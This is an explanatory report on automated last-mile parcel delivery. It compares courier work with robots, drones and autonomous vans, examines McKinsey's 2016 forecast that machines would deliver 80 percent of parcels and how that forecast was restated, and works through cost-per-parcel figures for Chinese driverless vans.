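# How automated last-mile parcel delivery affects courier jobs, prices and carrier revenues, and what became of the forecast for 2025

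## What is last-mile parcel delivery, and which parts of it can machines do?

Last-mile delivery is the final leg of a parcel's journey, from the local depot to the recipient. Carriers such as UPS, DHL and the Chinese company ZTO run this service for online shops and other senders, and couriers deliver the parcels. For more than a decade, carriers and technology companies have been trying to automate parts of this work with driverless vans, pavement robots and drones. In 2016 the consultancy McKinsey projected that such vehicles would deliver 80 percent of parcels within about ten years, and people still repeat the figure. How much of a courier's job a machine can take over depends on how couriers spend their day, and they spend less of it driving than one might guess.

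### A courier's round

In October 2016, surveyors accompanied 25 parcel rounds run by two carriers in central London. The average round lasted 7.3 hours and delivered 118 items to 72 customers, Allen, Piecyk and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of E-commerce on Last-Mile Light Goods Vehicle Activity*.

Before a round can start, someone has to sort the parcels and load the van. The two London carriers kept their rounds largely fixed from day to day but left the order of the stops to the courier. Neither used routing software to set the order. Such software sends the van to the customer's address, and in central London the van often cannot stop there.

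The couriers also drove 11.9 km a round within the delivery area, at an average of 7 km an hour, plus the trip out from the depot and back. They parked 37 times a round, nearly always on the street. Parking takes judgement. Dalla Chiara and Goodchild (2025) point out in *The role of walking in last-mile urban deliveries* that even the largest carriers let drivers decide where to stop, how far to walk and how many customers to serve from one spot.

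Couriers walk from the kerb to the customer. The London couriers walked 7.9 km per round, about 105 metres per customer. Once parked, they spent 4.1 minutes per customer unloading the parcel, walking and getting proof of delivery. In follow-up work in the City of London by FTC2050, the research project behind the survey, drivers needed stairs or lifts to reach roughly 15 to 20 percent of recipients.

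Delivering a parcel is harder when nobody is in, because only about 8 percent of the small goods that Britons buy online, by value, fit through a standard letterbox. The International Transport Forum's *The Final Frontier of Urban Logistics* (2024) cites a central London study in which 7 to 14 percent of weekday deliveries failed. Parcels that were not delivered the first time needed 2.4 attempts on average. Some carriers now try once and then divert the parcel to a pick-up point. Couriers also collect returns and other outgoing parcels, with nine items on an average London round and 62 on the busiest.

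The van was parked for 62 percent of the whole round. Central London is an extreme place to deliver, though, and the share differs elsewhere. A Swedish study cited by the International Transport Forum found 41 percent. Six earlier ride-alongs in Seattle, which Dalla Chiara and Goodchild describe, averaged about 80 percent, but one of the six, an overnight run to rural communities, was 80 percent driving. A self-driving van would therefore take over less than two-fifths of a London courier's round but most of a rural courier's.

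### What each machine takes over

| Machine | Tasks it takes over | Tasks it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous van | Driving | Loading, and everything between the kerb and the recipient |
| Delivery robot on the pavement | The short trip from a shop, van or small depot to the building | Loading, stairs, meeting the robot outside, most returns |
| Drone | The trip to a garden, landing point or locker | Loading, carrying the parcel indoors, heavy or bulky items |
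| Legged or wheeled-legged robot | Walking from van to door, and stairs for some models | Driving (unless the van is autonomous too), signatures, absent recipients |
| Parcel locker | Handing over, holding parcels for absent recipients, accepting returns | Driving, filling the locker, and the last stretch, which the recipient walks or drives |

An autonomous van has no driver on board, but a remote supervisor watches several vans and steps in when one gets stuck. If each van needs three minutes of help an hour, perhaps to get round a badly parked lorry, ten vans take up 30 minutes of one supervisor's hour, provided they do not all get stuck at once. How much human labour remains depends on how often the vans need help.

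Pavement robots are small. The International Transport Forum modelled two, with capacities of 10 kg and 45 kg, compared with 225 kg for a driverless road vehicle. The robots can reach the front of a building, but the recipient usually has to come out to meet them. The Forum notes that if there is no safe place to leave the parcel, a robot, like a courier, has to wait in the street or come back another day.

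The drone in the same model flies at up to 80 km an hour, carries about 2.25 kg and takes up nearly 4 square metres. Many consumer parcels are light enough for it, but it can carry only one per trip, and people in flats have no lawn for it to land on. The Forum therefore expects drones to do better in suburbs and the countryside than in city centres. Xinhua's *China uses autonomous vans and drones to boost rural delivery efficiency* (2026) describes much larger postal drones that can carry 100 kg in Heilongjiang, in China's far north-east, where snow often cuts villages off.

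Legged robots are being developed to handle the remaining obstacles, such as steps, garden paths and stairwells. Boston Dynamics has put a conveyor belt on Spot, its four-legged robot, so that it can carry packages the last 50 feet (15 metres) from van to front door (Popa, *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot*, 2026). In the company's video, Spot works with a human driver and hops out of the back of a van on the driver's route (TechSpot, *Boston Dynamics tests Spot as a delivery assistant that carries packages*, 2026). The British carrier Evri began testing a two-legged robot in September 2026, which Post & Parcel's *Evri Trials Two-Legged Delivery Robot in Europe* (2026) presents as a way to support couriers. TechRadar's *Evri trials the UK’s first two-legged robot courier* reports that the robot climbs stairs and handles 15 kg parcels, and that Evri does not intend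 it to replace anyone. *Wheel-legged robot dog dumps packages* (Holovnova, 2026) describes a robot with both wheels and legs that gets past obstacles and drops its parcel without anyone touching it. Its maker's press release, *Robot.com Unveils R-dog* (2026), calls it a "new concept". These are all trials and prototypes, and climbing stairs in a demonstration does not show that a robot could serve 72 customers a day.

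The parcel locker is perhaps the most effective device in the table. Couriers don't have to walk to each door, climb stairs or risk finding nobody home, because customers collect their parcels themselves. The International Transport Forum thinks lockers and pick-up shops may well improve city deliveries more than any robot.

### Shuttle runs and door delivery

Most of the driverless vans in Chinese news reports do not deliver to people's doors. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) describes a courier at an outlet of the carrier YTO Express in Foshan, in southern China, who loads bags of parcels into a van about the size of a golf cart and taps "depart" on his phone. In the mountains of Guizhou, the postal service runs a driverless vehicle between townships and villages as part of a network built around village stations, according to Guangming Online's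 *Smart unmanned delivery vehicles serve rural areas in SW China's Guizhou* (2026). In Hubei, vans travel to villages about 30 km from the distribution centre. The manager of a sorting centre there told Xinhua that each one does the work of two drivers and two vans. This saves driving, but the parcels still have to get from the van to the villagers.

These trips are shuttle runs, in which the vehicle takes parcels from a depot to a neighbourhood pick-up station, where people still sort them, hand them over or carry them onward. Shuttle runs suit today's machines much better than delivery to the recipient's door, because the route is fixed and somebody is waiting at the other end. The International Transport Forum similarly judged, on engineering grounds, that robots and drones fit the intermediate legs, such as restocking small depots with proper loading bays, better than the last few metres.

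Any count of "autonomous deliveries" depends on whether it includes all parcels carried by machines or only those brought to a door. A driverless van that takes 500 parcels to a station adds 500 to the first count and none to the second. Some arrangements fall in between. Xinhua's *中 택배업계 달라진다...드론·로봇·디지털 직원 등 AI 전환 '가속'* (2026), a Korean-language report on Chinese carriers, describes a drone lowering a box into a smart locker, which the customer later opens with a code. No courier takes part in the handover, but the customer still has to collect the parcel.

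### Why the last mile costs so much

Amar, Chandra and Ullrich (2026), in *How Cost Intelligence Is Reshaping Parcel Logistics*, put the last mile at 50 to 60 percent of total cost, based on a Boston Consulting Group study of carriers and large shippers in Europe and North America. The last mile costs so much because parcels travel together until then but are delivered separately. A lorry driver who hauls 1,000 parcels between two hubs in five hours spends 18 seconds on each. The London couriers averaged 3.7 minutes per item (7.3 hours for 118 items), about twelve times as long. The same pattern holds for larger freight. Brabänder and Braun (2020) describe forwarders who deliver barely more than one shipment to each destination, and for whom final distribution often makes up more than half the cost of a shipment.

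The severity of this problem depends on two quantities. The first is drop density, the number of delivery stops in a given area. Cohen, Leibert and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Last Mile Using a Simple Monte Carlo Model*, simulated a van visiting random points on a square grid. The van travelled 18.2 units per stop with 50 stops and 12.9 units per stop with 100 stops in the same square. So two carriers that each serve 50 addresses in one district would cut their combined distance by 29 percent if they merged their routes. Most of the gain comes from the first stops added, and beyond about 40 stops each extra one helps less. The model leaves out traffic and the search for parking, so it illustrates the principle but isn't a guide to any real city.

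The drop factor is the number of parcels a courier hands over at one stop. If each customer counts as a stop, the London average was 1.6 (118 items for 72 customers). Deliveries between businesses (B2B) tend to raise the drop factor, since an office may take several parcels against one signature. Deliveries to consumers from any sender (X2C) lower it, and Amar and colleagues put it at one to two on residential routes. Households are also more spread out than offices and more often empty during the day, so the growth of online shopping has made the average parcel harder to deliver.

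Couriers recover some of this by serving several customers from one parking place. Dalla Chiara and Goodchild tracked a Seattle parcel courier who averaged 3.4 deliveries each time the van stopped. Their regression implies that five deliveries in five nearby buildings keep the van parked about 3.6 times as long as one delivery does, rather than five times. That sample covered only one driver over 24 days, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but it shows why a machine that carries one parcel at a time is at a disadvantage. Lockers save more time because a courier can leave many parcels at a single stop, with no failed attempts. Carriers in the Boston Consulting Group study estimated that dropping parcels at lockers and shops costs 30 to 40 percent less than taking them to the doorstep.

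### Who couriers work for

Some couriers are employees of the carrier, as UPS drivers in the United States are. Others work for subcontractors, smaller firms that the carrier pays to cover certain routes. Amazon organises much of its American delivery this way. A third group finds work through platforms, apps that offer single trips or blocks of hours to people who usually count as self-employed and use their own car or bicycle. The International Transport Forum uses the term "crowd shippers" for delivery workers whom logistics operators do not employ directly, and reports that their numbers have grown in many places. These categories overlap, since some carriers also contract directly with self-employed couriers.

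A courier's work arrangement affects what anyone can observe when a machine takes over the route. An employee's lost job appears in the carrier's headcount, but a subcontractor's driver was never counted there, and a platform courier may only receive fewer delivery offers.

### Parcels and hot meals

Platform couriers and pavement robots are both best known for delivering restaurant food. Starship Technologies built up its fleet by delivering meals on university campuses, and Serve Robotics works with Uber Eats. Meals are easier than parcels for a small robot to deliver. In Allen and colleagues' comparison, a parcel carrier's van typically takes 50 to 200 orders on a round, and the driver often misses the recipient and brings back many returns. A takeaway trip has one order, usually arrives within an hour and almost never fails, because the customer is waiting for it. A robot with room for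 a single bag can do that job, although the customer may have to come down to the street.

FTC2050's (2018) study of same-day delivery in Britain also treated takeaway meals and groceries as separate sectors from the gig-economy firms that carry parcels and documents. Allen and colleagues estimated that Britons received about 270 million takeaway orders and 900 million parcels a year around 2016. A robot company's total of completed trips may therefore consist largely of meals, so the total alone doesn't show how many parcels its robots delivered.

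## What exactly did McKinsey predict in 2016?

In September 2016 McKinsey published *Parcel delivery: The future of last mile*, a report on how parcels would reach their recipients about ten years later. Its central forecast has two halves, and most people repeat only one. McKinsey's *How customer demands are reshaping last-mile delivery*, a short article based on the report, gives both: autonomous vehicles, a term that covers drones, would bring consumers close to 100 percent of their parcels (X2C) and would carry 80 percent of parcels of every kind. Cyclists would bring about 2 percent, in the small market for instant delivery, and traditional delivery would account for the remaining 20 percent or so. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100, presumably because McKinsey rounded them.)

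If machines carry every consumer parcel and nothing else, they carry 80 percent of all parcels only if consumers receive 80 percent of them. If consumers receive 70 percent, machines must also carry a third of the deliveries between businesses to reach that share. The 80 percent figure therefore depends on how much people shop online as well as on how good the machines get. The claim about consumer parcels is bolder than the 80 percent figure because it allows for almost no households that a machine can't serve or that would rather not use one.

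### Vans for the towns, drones for the countryside

McKinsey expected autonomous vans with parcel lockers to make most of the automated deliveries. Such a van has compartments instead of an open load space. It stops outside the address, and the recipient comes down to the kerb and opens the right compartment. The 80 percent includes these parcels, even though they are not delivered to the door.

McKinsey divided the work between vans and drones by how close together the stops were. In towns and cities, the vans would deliver regular parcels, same-day orders and parcels booked for a time window. Drones would serve rural areas, where a van has to drive a long way between stops. *The Urban Last Mile Problem* (2018), a research paper, cites McKinsey's work as concluding that autonomous drones are viable only in rural areas. The paper proposes flying parcels to people's balconies and sets out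 to show that drones could work in dense cities too.

McKinsey predicted that people on bikes would continue to make instant deliveries in cities. Jürgen Schröder, the McKinsey partner who presented the findings, explains in Supply Chain Management Review's *Fast Deliveries to Grow by 40 Percent Year on Year Until 2025* that there was no cost-effective automated option for immediate deliveries and groceries. Much of the work pavement robots have done since is quick restaurant delivery, which is close to the segment McKinsey expected cyclists to keep.

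McKinsey also expected human couriers to keep serving large business customers. These customers receive many parcels per stop (a high "drop factor"), so automation would save less time per parcel. Some also need special handling, such as for clothes shipped on hangers. McKinsey expected couriers to keep delivering groceries too, because people would still want someone to carry the crates up to their flat and take returns directly.

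The grocery exception raises a problem for the rest of the forecast, because couriers carry ordinary parcels upstairs too. McKinsey's forecast holds only if nearly all recipients on upper floors come down to the street. That is plausible for a small box if the service is cheap enough, but much less obvious for a heavy one or for a recipient who has trouble walking.

### The evidence behind the figure

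McKinsey drew on a survey of more than 4,700 people in China, Germany and the United States, a proprietary tool for comparing delivery costs, and a scan of about 300 start-ups.

The survey used a form of conjoint analysis, a method for finding out what people value without asking them directly. Respondents see a series of made-up offers that differ in several features, such as price and speed, and say which they would take. If a shopper prefers same-day delivery for €3 to free delivery in two days, but switches to the free option once same-day costs €6, the extra speed is worth between €3 and €6 to that shopper. From thousands of such choices, a statistical model can estimate what each feature is worth to different groups of customers. A known weakness of the method is that respondents don't spend real money.

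Nearly 25 percent of respondents, and just over 30 percent of younger ones, were willing to pay a significant premium for same-day or instant delivery. Only 2 percent would pay enough to make instant delivery viable if customers had to cover its full extra cost. Most people wanted the cheapest option, though the reported share varies. *Drones or delivery bots?* (Leenders, 2016) gives 70 percent, while Supply Chain Management Review reports that almost 80 percent always chose the cheapest standard home delivery. Asked what they would pay for faster delivery, about half of Americans surveyed said around one dollar, and one in six said three to five dollars.

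These answers support the first step of McKinsey's argument, which is that most shoppers choose on price, so the cheapest delivery method should win most of the market. The second step, that machines would be the cheapest method in high-wage countries, comes from McKinsey's cost tool. The tool is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun it and have to judge it by the assumptions McKinsey published, which are covered in the next section.

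The survey gives weaker support for the claim that nearly everyone would accept the machines. A little more than 40 percent of respondents said they would use an autonomous van with lockers, as did about half of the younger ones. The prediction that machines would deliver almost all consumer parcels assumes that most of the others would accept them once they saw the price. They might, since respondents were price-sensitive, but the survey doesn't show that they would. McKinsey also wrote that 60 percent of consumers were in favour of drone delivery or "at least indifferent" to it, which combines supporters with people who had no opinion.

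McKinsey relied on judgement to predict how fast carriers would replace couriers, because none of this evidence measures that. Shoppers can't tell a surveyor when a van will be able to drive itself, and a cost comparison shows only which method is cheaper once it works. A count of start-ups shows what entrepreneurs are attempting, but many start-ups fail. McKinsey named public sentiment, regulation and labour costs as what would speed up or slow the change. It argued that regulation would stop being an obstacle within ten years because the large car companies would push for changes to the rules. The article ends by warning companies in high-wage countries that they will lose their chance in the last mile if they are slow to act. McKinsey sells advice to such companies. This isn't a reason to dismiss the forecast, but its urgency deserves closer scrutiny.

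### The other predictions

The report and the article contain several other checkable predictions, which are useful because a forecaster can predict the parcel market correctly and still be wrong about automated delivery.

| Subject | What McKinsey expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels in the United States | About 25 billion a year, twice the earlier volume | 2025 |
| Parcels in Germany | About 5 billion a year, also a doubling | 2025 |
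| Same-day and instant delivery | A combined 20 to 25 percent of the market | 2025 |
| Delivery drones in the United States | About 250,000 | Part of the ten-year vision |
| Fixed parcel lockers | Unlikely to take off | Part of the ten-year vision |
| Crowdsourced delivery (by platform couriers) | A minor role | Part of the ten-year vision |
| Developing countries | No major technology change in the last mile, because labour stays cheap | Next five to ten years |
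| Regulation, including liability for accidents | Obstacles overcome | Next ten years |

McKinsey's volume forecasts cautiously extrapolated existing growth. Parcel markets in countries such as Germany and the United States were growing by 7 to 10 percent a year, and a market growing at 7 percent doubles in about ten years.

The forecast for fast delivery was far more ambitious. Same-day and instant delivery had less than 1 percent of the market at the time, and Supply Chain Management Review reports that McKinsey expected growth of around 40 percent a year. These numbers are only roughly consistent. A business that grows 40 percent a year is 29 times as large after ten years. If the whole market doubles over the same period, a 1 percent share becomes about 14 percent. Reaching a 20 percent share would take growth of nearly 45 percent a year.

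A rough calculation shows that drones played a small part in the forecast, at least in the United States. If 250,000 drones each made 20 deliveries a day (20 is only an illustration), they would carry about 1.8 billion parcels a year, or 7 percent of 25 billion. Since 80 percent of 25 billion is 20 billion parcels a year, or about 55 million a day, vans would have to carry nearly all of them.

McKinsey seems to have changed its mind about lockers quickly. In a later report, it scored more than 20 ways to improve urban delivery by cost, feasibility, and benefits to customers and the environment. According to Quartz's *Sorry, drones and self-driving cars won't be delivering your Amazon packages*, the top six included drop boxes in businesses and residential buildings, small self-driving vehicles, shared urban warehouses, electric vehicles, and pooling loads between carriers. Quartz does not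 list aerial drones among the top solutions.

The prediction about developing countries is hard to test because McKinsey didn't specify in the article whether China counts as one, and the shuttle runs in Foshan, Guizhou and Hubei are all in China. McKinsey surveyed Chinese consumers alongside Germans and Americans, but expected early adoption to be concentrated in developed countries with high labour costs.

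### Ten years, or 2025?

The report's market forecasts for 2025 cover parcel volumes and the share of fast delivery. Its description of automated delivery is for "within the next ten years", a period that ends in September 2026. The article drawn from the report gives no date for the 80 percent figure, although people usually cite it as a forecast for 2025.

McKinsey also hedged. It limited early adoption to developed countries and, in the passage on timing, concluded only that the change would probably "kick in" within ten years. That could happen long before the share reaches 80 percent. On that reading, a few thousand driverless vans would be enough to prove McKinsey right, and the forecast would mean very little. The ten-year vision is a fairer test because it gives both a share and a period.

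Within about five weeks, trade journalists had changed the date of McKinsey's forecast that autonomous vehicles would deliver 80 percent of parcels from ten years away to 2025. On 20 September 2016, InternetRetailing's *US and German parcel delivery markets expected to double by 2025* (2016) still put the 80 percent "ten years from now" and used 2025 in its headline only for market size. Post & Parcel's *German parcel delivery market to double by 2025*, from the same month, has a similar headline and repeats the report's advice to "get ready for a world where autonomous vehicles deliver 80% of parcels", with no date. Then Vogel (2016), in *Zo worden pakketjes in 2025 bezorgd*, told Dutch retailers how parcels would be delivered in 2025, although the article's text refers to the coming ten years. By 24 October, Leenders had written that McKinsey predicted unmanned vehicles would make 80 percent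 of all deliveries by 2025, though he kept the point that the pace would depend on labour costs.

The 2025 date has some backing from inside McKinsey, so journalists are not solely to blame for it. Supply Chain Management Review reports that Schröder himself expected that autonomous delivery of around 80 percent of parcels would be possible by 2025. But he was talking about what would be possible, and a carrier may be able to automate a route years before doing so is profitable or before it has bought the vans.

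Academic papers later repeated the figure in different forms. *The Urban Last Mile Problem* says autonomous vehicles will deliver 80 percent of parcels "in the future". *Multimodal Autonomous Last Mile Delivery System Design and Application* (2020) says they will deliver "up to 80 percent of all items by 2025". The words "up to" turn an expected share into a maximum, so any smaller share would also fit the prediction. Neither passage mentions that McKinsey expected developed countries to adopt the vehicles first, or that it treated consumer and business parcels differently.

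As of December 2026, both 2025 and the ten-year period have passed, so the choice between them matters less than it once did.

### What others expected

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made the best-known earlier forecast in a television interview on 1 December 2013. He showed the interviewer two small eight-rotor drones, which *Amazon aims for drone delivery* (Dillow, 2013) describes as the basis for a 30-minute delivery service. CBS News' *Amazon unveils futuristic plan* reports that Bezos thought the service could reach customers in as little as four to five years (late 2017 or 2018), after more safety tests and approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air-safety regulator.

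This forecast was also reported less cautiously than Bezos had made it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon drone delivery service could be active by 2017* put the early end of the range in its headline and opened by stating that Amazon would be delivering by drone in five years. Bezos had described a more limited service, in which drones would fly within ten miles of a warehouse and would not carry items like kayaks or table saws. He thought that range would cover a large part of the population in urban areas, whereas McKinsey expected drones to be used mainly in rural areas.

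Bezos predicted that a service would start, so Amazon could have proved him right with a single working site. McKinsey predicted that a technology would take over a market, and carriers would have to replace most of their delivery operations to reach its 80 percent. A successful drone launch is therefore weak evidence that McKinsey's forecast is coming true.

McKinsey's own study of the truck industry, *Delivering change*, was much more modest about self-driving vehicles. It drew on interviews with more than 250 decision makers in commercial transport and a survey of over 3,000 consumers in the same three countries. According to a German summary, Qualität ist Mehrwert's *2025 fährt jeder dritte Lkw teilautonom*, McKinsey forecast that in 2025 probably one in three commercial vehicles sold in Europe would be able to drive itself in certain situations. Since lorries stay on the road for years,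 the share of all lorries with that ability would be lower. The summary's headline, which translates as "In 2025 every third lorry drives partly autonomously", doesn't distinguish between lorries sold that year and all lorries on the road.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. They cover different vehicles, slow electric vans on city streets and lorries on motorways, and a carrier could in principle replace its vans faster than hauliers replace their lorries. Still, the truck study predicted that most new vehicles would still have a driver on board for at least part of the trip, while the parcel study predicted vans with nobody on board, even though city streets are harder to drive than motorways.

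Some logistics researchers doubted the prediction in McKinsey's later urban delivery report that change would "happen faster than many people expect". Rudi Leuschne, a supply chain researcher at Rutgers University, told Quartz that some of the proposed solutions had been around for a long time and that the difficulty was to "line up everyone to make it happen". Competing carriers would have to cooperate, and cities would have to adapt existing streets and buildings. He expected no huge changes soon. Chris Caplice, then director of the Center for Transportation and Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called much of the technology "more evolutionary than revolutionary" and thought that delivering parcels to city addresses with self-driving trucks and drones was probably a long way off.

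## How does removing the driver change the cost of a parcel?

McKinsey's forecast assumes that machines will be the cheapest way to deliver a parcel wherever wages are high. McKinsey published enough of its inputs for readers to roughly reconstruct the calculation. The same calculation helps interpret the costs that people in the industry quote today, which range from about one US cent for a parcel to several dollars for a meal.

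### The formula

A courier and a van together cost the carrier w + v an hour. Here w is the hourly cost of labour, and v is the hourly cost of the van, including its purchase price spread over its life, energy, insurance and repairs. If the courier delivers n parcels an hour, each parcel costs:

(w + v) / n

Suppose labour costs €20 an hour and the van costs €4.50 an hour, or about €10,000 a year over 2,200 working hours. At about 16 items an hour, the pace of the London couriers in 2016, a parcel then costs about €1.50.

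An autonomous van has no courier on board, but its remote supervisor still earns a wage. If one supervisor watches k vans, each van bears 1/k of that wage. With c for the autonomous van's own hourly cost and m for the parcels it delivers in an hour, each parcel costs:

(w/k + c) / m

If the two vans deliver equally fast, the autonomous one is cheaper whenever its extra hourly cost, c − v, is smaller than the wages it saves, w − w/k.

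### Rebuilding McKinsey's saving

McKinsey assumed that labour costs €20 an hour in a high-wage country and that one supervisor could watch eight to ten vans. It concluded that autonomous vans would save 40 percent or more, and that they would break even where labour costs about €10 to €12 an hour. We can infer from the break-even wage how much more McKinsey thought an autonomous van would cost, but the arithmetic that follows is our reconstruction, not McKinsey's.

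Suppose the break-even wage is €11, each supervisor oversees nine vans, and both kinds of van deliver the same number of parcels an hour (n = m). The two methods cost the same at that wage, so 11 + v = 11/9 + c. Excluding wages, the autonomous van therefore costs €9.78 an hour more than the ordinary one (c − v).

If the wage rises to €20 an hour, removing the courier saves that amount, but the supervisor costs €2.22 and the more expensive van adds €9.78, leaving a net saving of €8 an hour. If v, the hourly cost of the ordinary van, is €4 to €5, the courier and van together cost €24 to €25 an hour. The saving is therefore about a third, well short of 40 percent.

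A faster autonomous van wouldn't close the gap. Autonomous delivery costs the same as a courier at a wage of €11, and it can't get cheaper as wages rise, so it costs at least as much at a wage of €20 as it did at €11. The saving at €20 is therefore at most 9/(20 + v), or 36 to 37.5 percent, whatever the values of k and m. With a break-even wage of €10, the maximum would be 40 to 42 percent, but the saving would reach it only if supervision were free.

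McKinsey must therefore have made another assumption for its 40 percent saving to fit the threshold it gave. One guess is that the threshold was above break-even, since a carrier has little reason to replace its fleet for a saving of 1 or 2 percent. If carriers switch only once they save 15 percent, and they reach that point at €11, the same formula gives a saving of about 42 percent at €20.

Savings rise quickly with the first few vans per supervisor, then level off. In the reconstruction, with v at €4.50, the saving is about 1 percent with two vans per supervisor, 25 percent with five, 33 percent with nine and 38 percent with twenty. Beyond about ten, the carrier saves more by making vans cheaper than by giving each supervisor more of them.

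### What a van costs in China

Autonomous vans have become much cheaper. Yu Enyuan, the founder of the Chinese van maker Neolix, says the hardware for one vehicle costs less than RMB 100,000, down from RMB 300,000 to 500,000 five years earlier (People's Daily, *Over 6,000 autonomous delivery vehicles in operation across China*, 2025). *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026) describes these figures as Neolix's production costs and converts them to a fall from between €40,000 and €67,000 to about €13,400.

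Buyers also pay for the driving software. Li Li, who runs a courier outlet, gives prices that include five years of software fees in Lu's *Chinese Couriers Buy More Self-Driving Vans as Product Prices Fall* (2025). A van cost about RMB 200,000 at the start of 2024, RMB 130,000 to 140,000 a year later, and RMB 100,000 by September 2025. These prices don't all cover the same model or services. In the summer of 2026, Neolix's X6 sold for RMB 125,000, or RMB 2,600 a month for four years, in Juye, a county in eastern China, according to 齐鲁晚报's *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车*, a local newspaper's report on how businesses there use the vans. Both options included five years of maintenance and liability insurance.

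The research firm iResearch itemises the monthly cost of a van of this size in *2025年中国无人城配车行业白皮书* (2026), a white paper on driverless city vans.

| Monthly cost in RMB | Electric van with driver | Autonomous van |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, spread over five years | 1,333 | 2,083 |
| Driver's pay | 6,000 | none |
| Energy | 600 | 500 |
| Insurance and maintenance | 300 | none listed |
| Total | 8,233 | 2,583 |

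The autonomous van comes out 69 percent cheaper. iResearch lists no insurance, maintenance or service fee for it, presumably because the maker bundles them into the price, as in Juye.

An ordinary van (v in the formula) costs RMB 2,233 a month and an autonomous one (c) costs RMB 2,583. The difference is RMB 350 a month, or about €0.24 an hour if each van works 200 hours a month, compared with about €10 an hour in the McKinsey reconstruction. This smaller difference lowers the break-even wage. If one supervisor oversees nine vans and each autonomous van delivers as many parcels as an ordinary one, the autonomous van saves money wherever a driver costs more than about RMB 400 a month. This helps explain why Chinese carriers buy autonomous vans even though they pay wages far below McKinsey's threshold.

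Carriers outside China may face very different costs. Yu told People's Daily that Neolix's hardware costs a tenth as much as similar products overseas. At ten times the Chinese price, about €134,000, the purchase alone comes to €11 an hour over five years of 200-hour months, which is close to the extra cost that McKinsey's numbers imply. Yu sells vans, however, so he has an incentive to make foreign ones look expensive. In KrASIA's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain*, a Neolix executive named Zhao says an autonomous van is "20–30% cheaper than a commercial vehicle" because it needs no cabin, air conditioner or audio player. If that were generally true, c could fall below v and there would be no wage threshold. But iResearch's autonomous van costs RMB 125,000 to buy and its ordinary one RMB 80,000, so Zhao is probably comparing with a more expensive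 kind of commercial vehicle.

Today's Chinese prices may also not last. 第一财经's *比司机便宜一半，无人物流车还是不赚钱* (roughly, "Half the price of a driver, and driverless vans still don't make money", 2026) cites Lian Chaochun, a deputy general manager at the vehicle maker SAIC Maxus, who puts the cost of an autonomous van at RMB 2,000 to 2,500 a month. Several large customers have received bids below RMB 2,000, which is less than break-even, and Lian expects prices to return to a reasonable level. One remedy under discussion is to use each van for one carrier's orders by day and another's by night, which would spread the monthly cost over more parcels.

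In China, removing the driver still roughly halves a van's monthly cost under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If both vans in iResearch's comparison last three years instead of five, and the carrier pays separately for one supervisor, on a driver's wage, for every ten autonomous vans, the driven van costs about RMB 9,100 a month and the autonomous one about RMB 4,600.

### From a monthly cost to a cost per parcel

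The most widely repeated figures are costs per parcel. In Lu's *China's Courier Hubs Embrace Driverless Delivery Amid Rising Costs, Producer Discounts* (2025), Li Li puts the cost of delivering a parcel by autonomous van at RMB 0.06, about 62 percent less than with a human courier. A Neolix dealer in Juye gave 齐鲁晚报 a similar figure for a fully loaded van. Tech Buzz China's *The Vans That Beat the Robotaxis* (2025) divides monthly costs of RMB 9,600 with a driver and RMB 3,766 without one by about 30,000 parcels.

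| Source | With a driver (RMB per parcel) | Autonomous van (RMB per parcel) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Li, outlet head, in Lu | 0.16 (implied) | 0.06 | 62% |
| Neolix dealer, in 齐鲁晚报 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 67% |
| Tech Buzz China | 0.32 | 0.126 | 61% |

These costs are low because the vans are full. At iResearch's figure of RMB 2,583 a month, a van has to carry about 1,400 parcels a day to bring the cost down to RMB 0.06 a parcel. People's Daily describes an outlet of the carrier Yunda in Yueyang, in central China, where six vans deliver more than 10,000 parcels a day to community stations. That is about 1,700 parcels per van, or RMB 0.05 a parcel at the same monthly cost.

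The average van probably carries far fewer parcels. According to the same article, ZTO's fleet of more than 2,000 vans carries over 200,000 parcels a day, or about 100 per van. At that rate, the same monthly cost comes to RMB 0.86 a parcel. A van with a driver and 1,000 parcels a day would cost RMB 0.27 a parcel. So a carrier that replaces a full driven van with an autonomous one carrying 100 parcels a day saves the driver's wage but roughly triples its cost per parcel.

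Savings per parcel can mislead in the opposite direction. According to 肖 (2026), in *深圳无人物流车超837辆 已开放线路2713条*, Shenzhen's 837 autonomous vans made 3.16 million deliveries in June 2026 and saved about RMB 3.08 million. That is nearly RMB 1 per delivery. Tech Buzz China describes a hub in Wuhan where three vans take 5,000 to 6,000 orders a day to five stations and save RMB 15,000 to 20,000 a month, which works out at only about RMB 0.10 an order. Yet each Wuhan van saves more money, at least RMB 5,000 a month against about RMB 3,700 in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen vans averaged 126 deliveries a day, so the wages they save are spread thinly over Wuhan's orders and thickly over Shenzhen's. (One Shenzhen "delivery" may also contain several parcels.)

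The saving per van matters to a carrier deciding whether to buy one. Tech Buzz China puts the average payback period at about 15 months on routes with enough parcels.

### Why these are not the costs of door delivery

These vans don't take most parcels all the way to the customer. In Yueyang, the van makes a shuttle run of about ten minutes to a community parcel station, where someone unlocks it, unloads it and sends it back. The cost per parcel is low because a thousand parcels share one short trip, whereas a courier's visit to a door usually delivers one or two.

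In 2024 the carrier YTO spent RMB 2.09 on the average parcel, including RMB 1.27 on last-mile delivery, according to iResearch's breakdown of its accounts. The three comparisons in the table above imply savings of RMB 0.10 to 0.19 a parcel. That is 8 to 15 percent of YTO's last-mile cost, even though the shuttle run itself becomes more than 60 percent cheaper.

The saving can be larger where couriers used to fetch their own parcels. China Daily describes Zhang Fan, a Shenzhen courier who travelled nearly six kilometres each way, four times a day, to collect parcels. An autonomous van now leaves them a few hundred metres from his customers. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports Yu Enyuan's estimate that couriers spend about four hours of a ten-hour day on transport and six on stairs, pick-ups and deliveries. If all of YTO's RMB 1.27 paid for courier time, and autonomous vans removed 40 percent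 of that time at a cost of RMB 0.06 to 0.13 a parcel, the last mile would cost 30 to 35 percent less. This saving is an upper limit, and it requires couriers to handle more parcels in the freed hours or carriers to pay for fewer hours.

iResearch divides the courier's day differently, with 20 percent at the outlet, 40 percent on the way to customers, 10 percent on the way back and only 30 percent at the delivery end. It then suggests that couriers could spend all their time there once vans do the rest. That seems too neat, because a courier still has to collect parcels from the van and walk between buildings.

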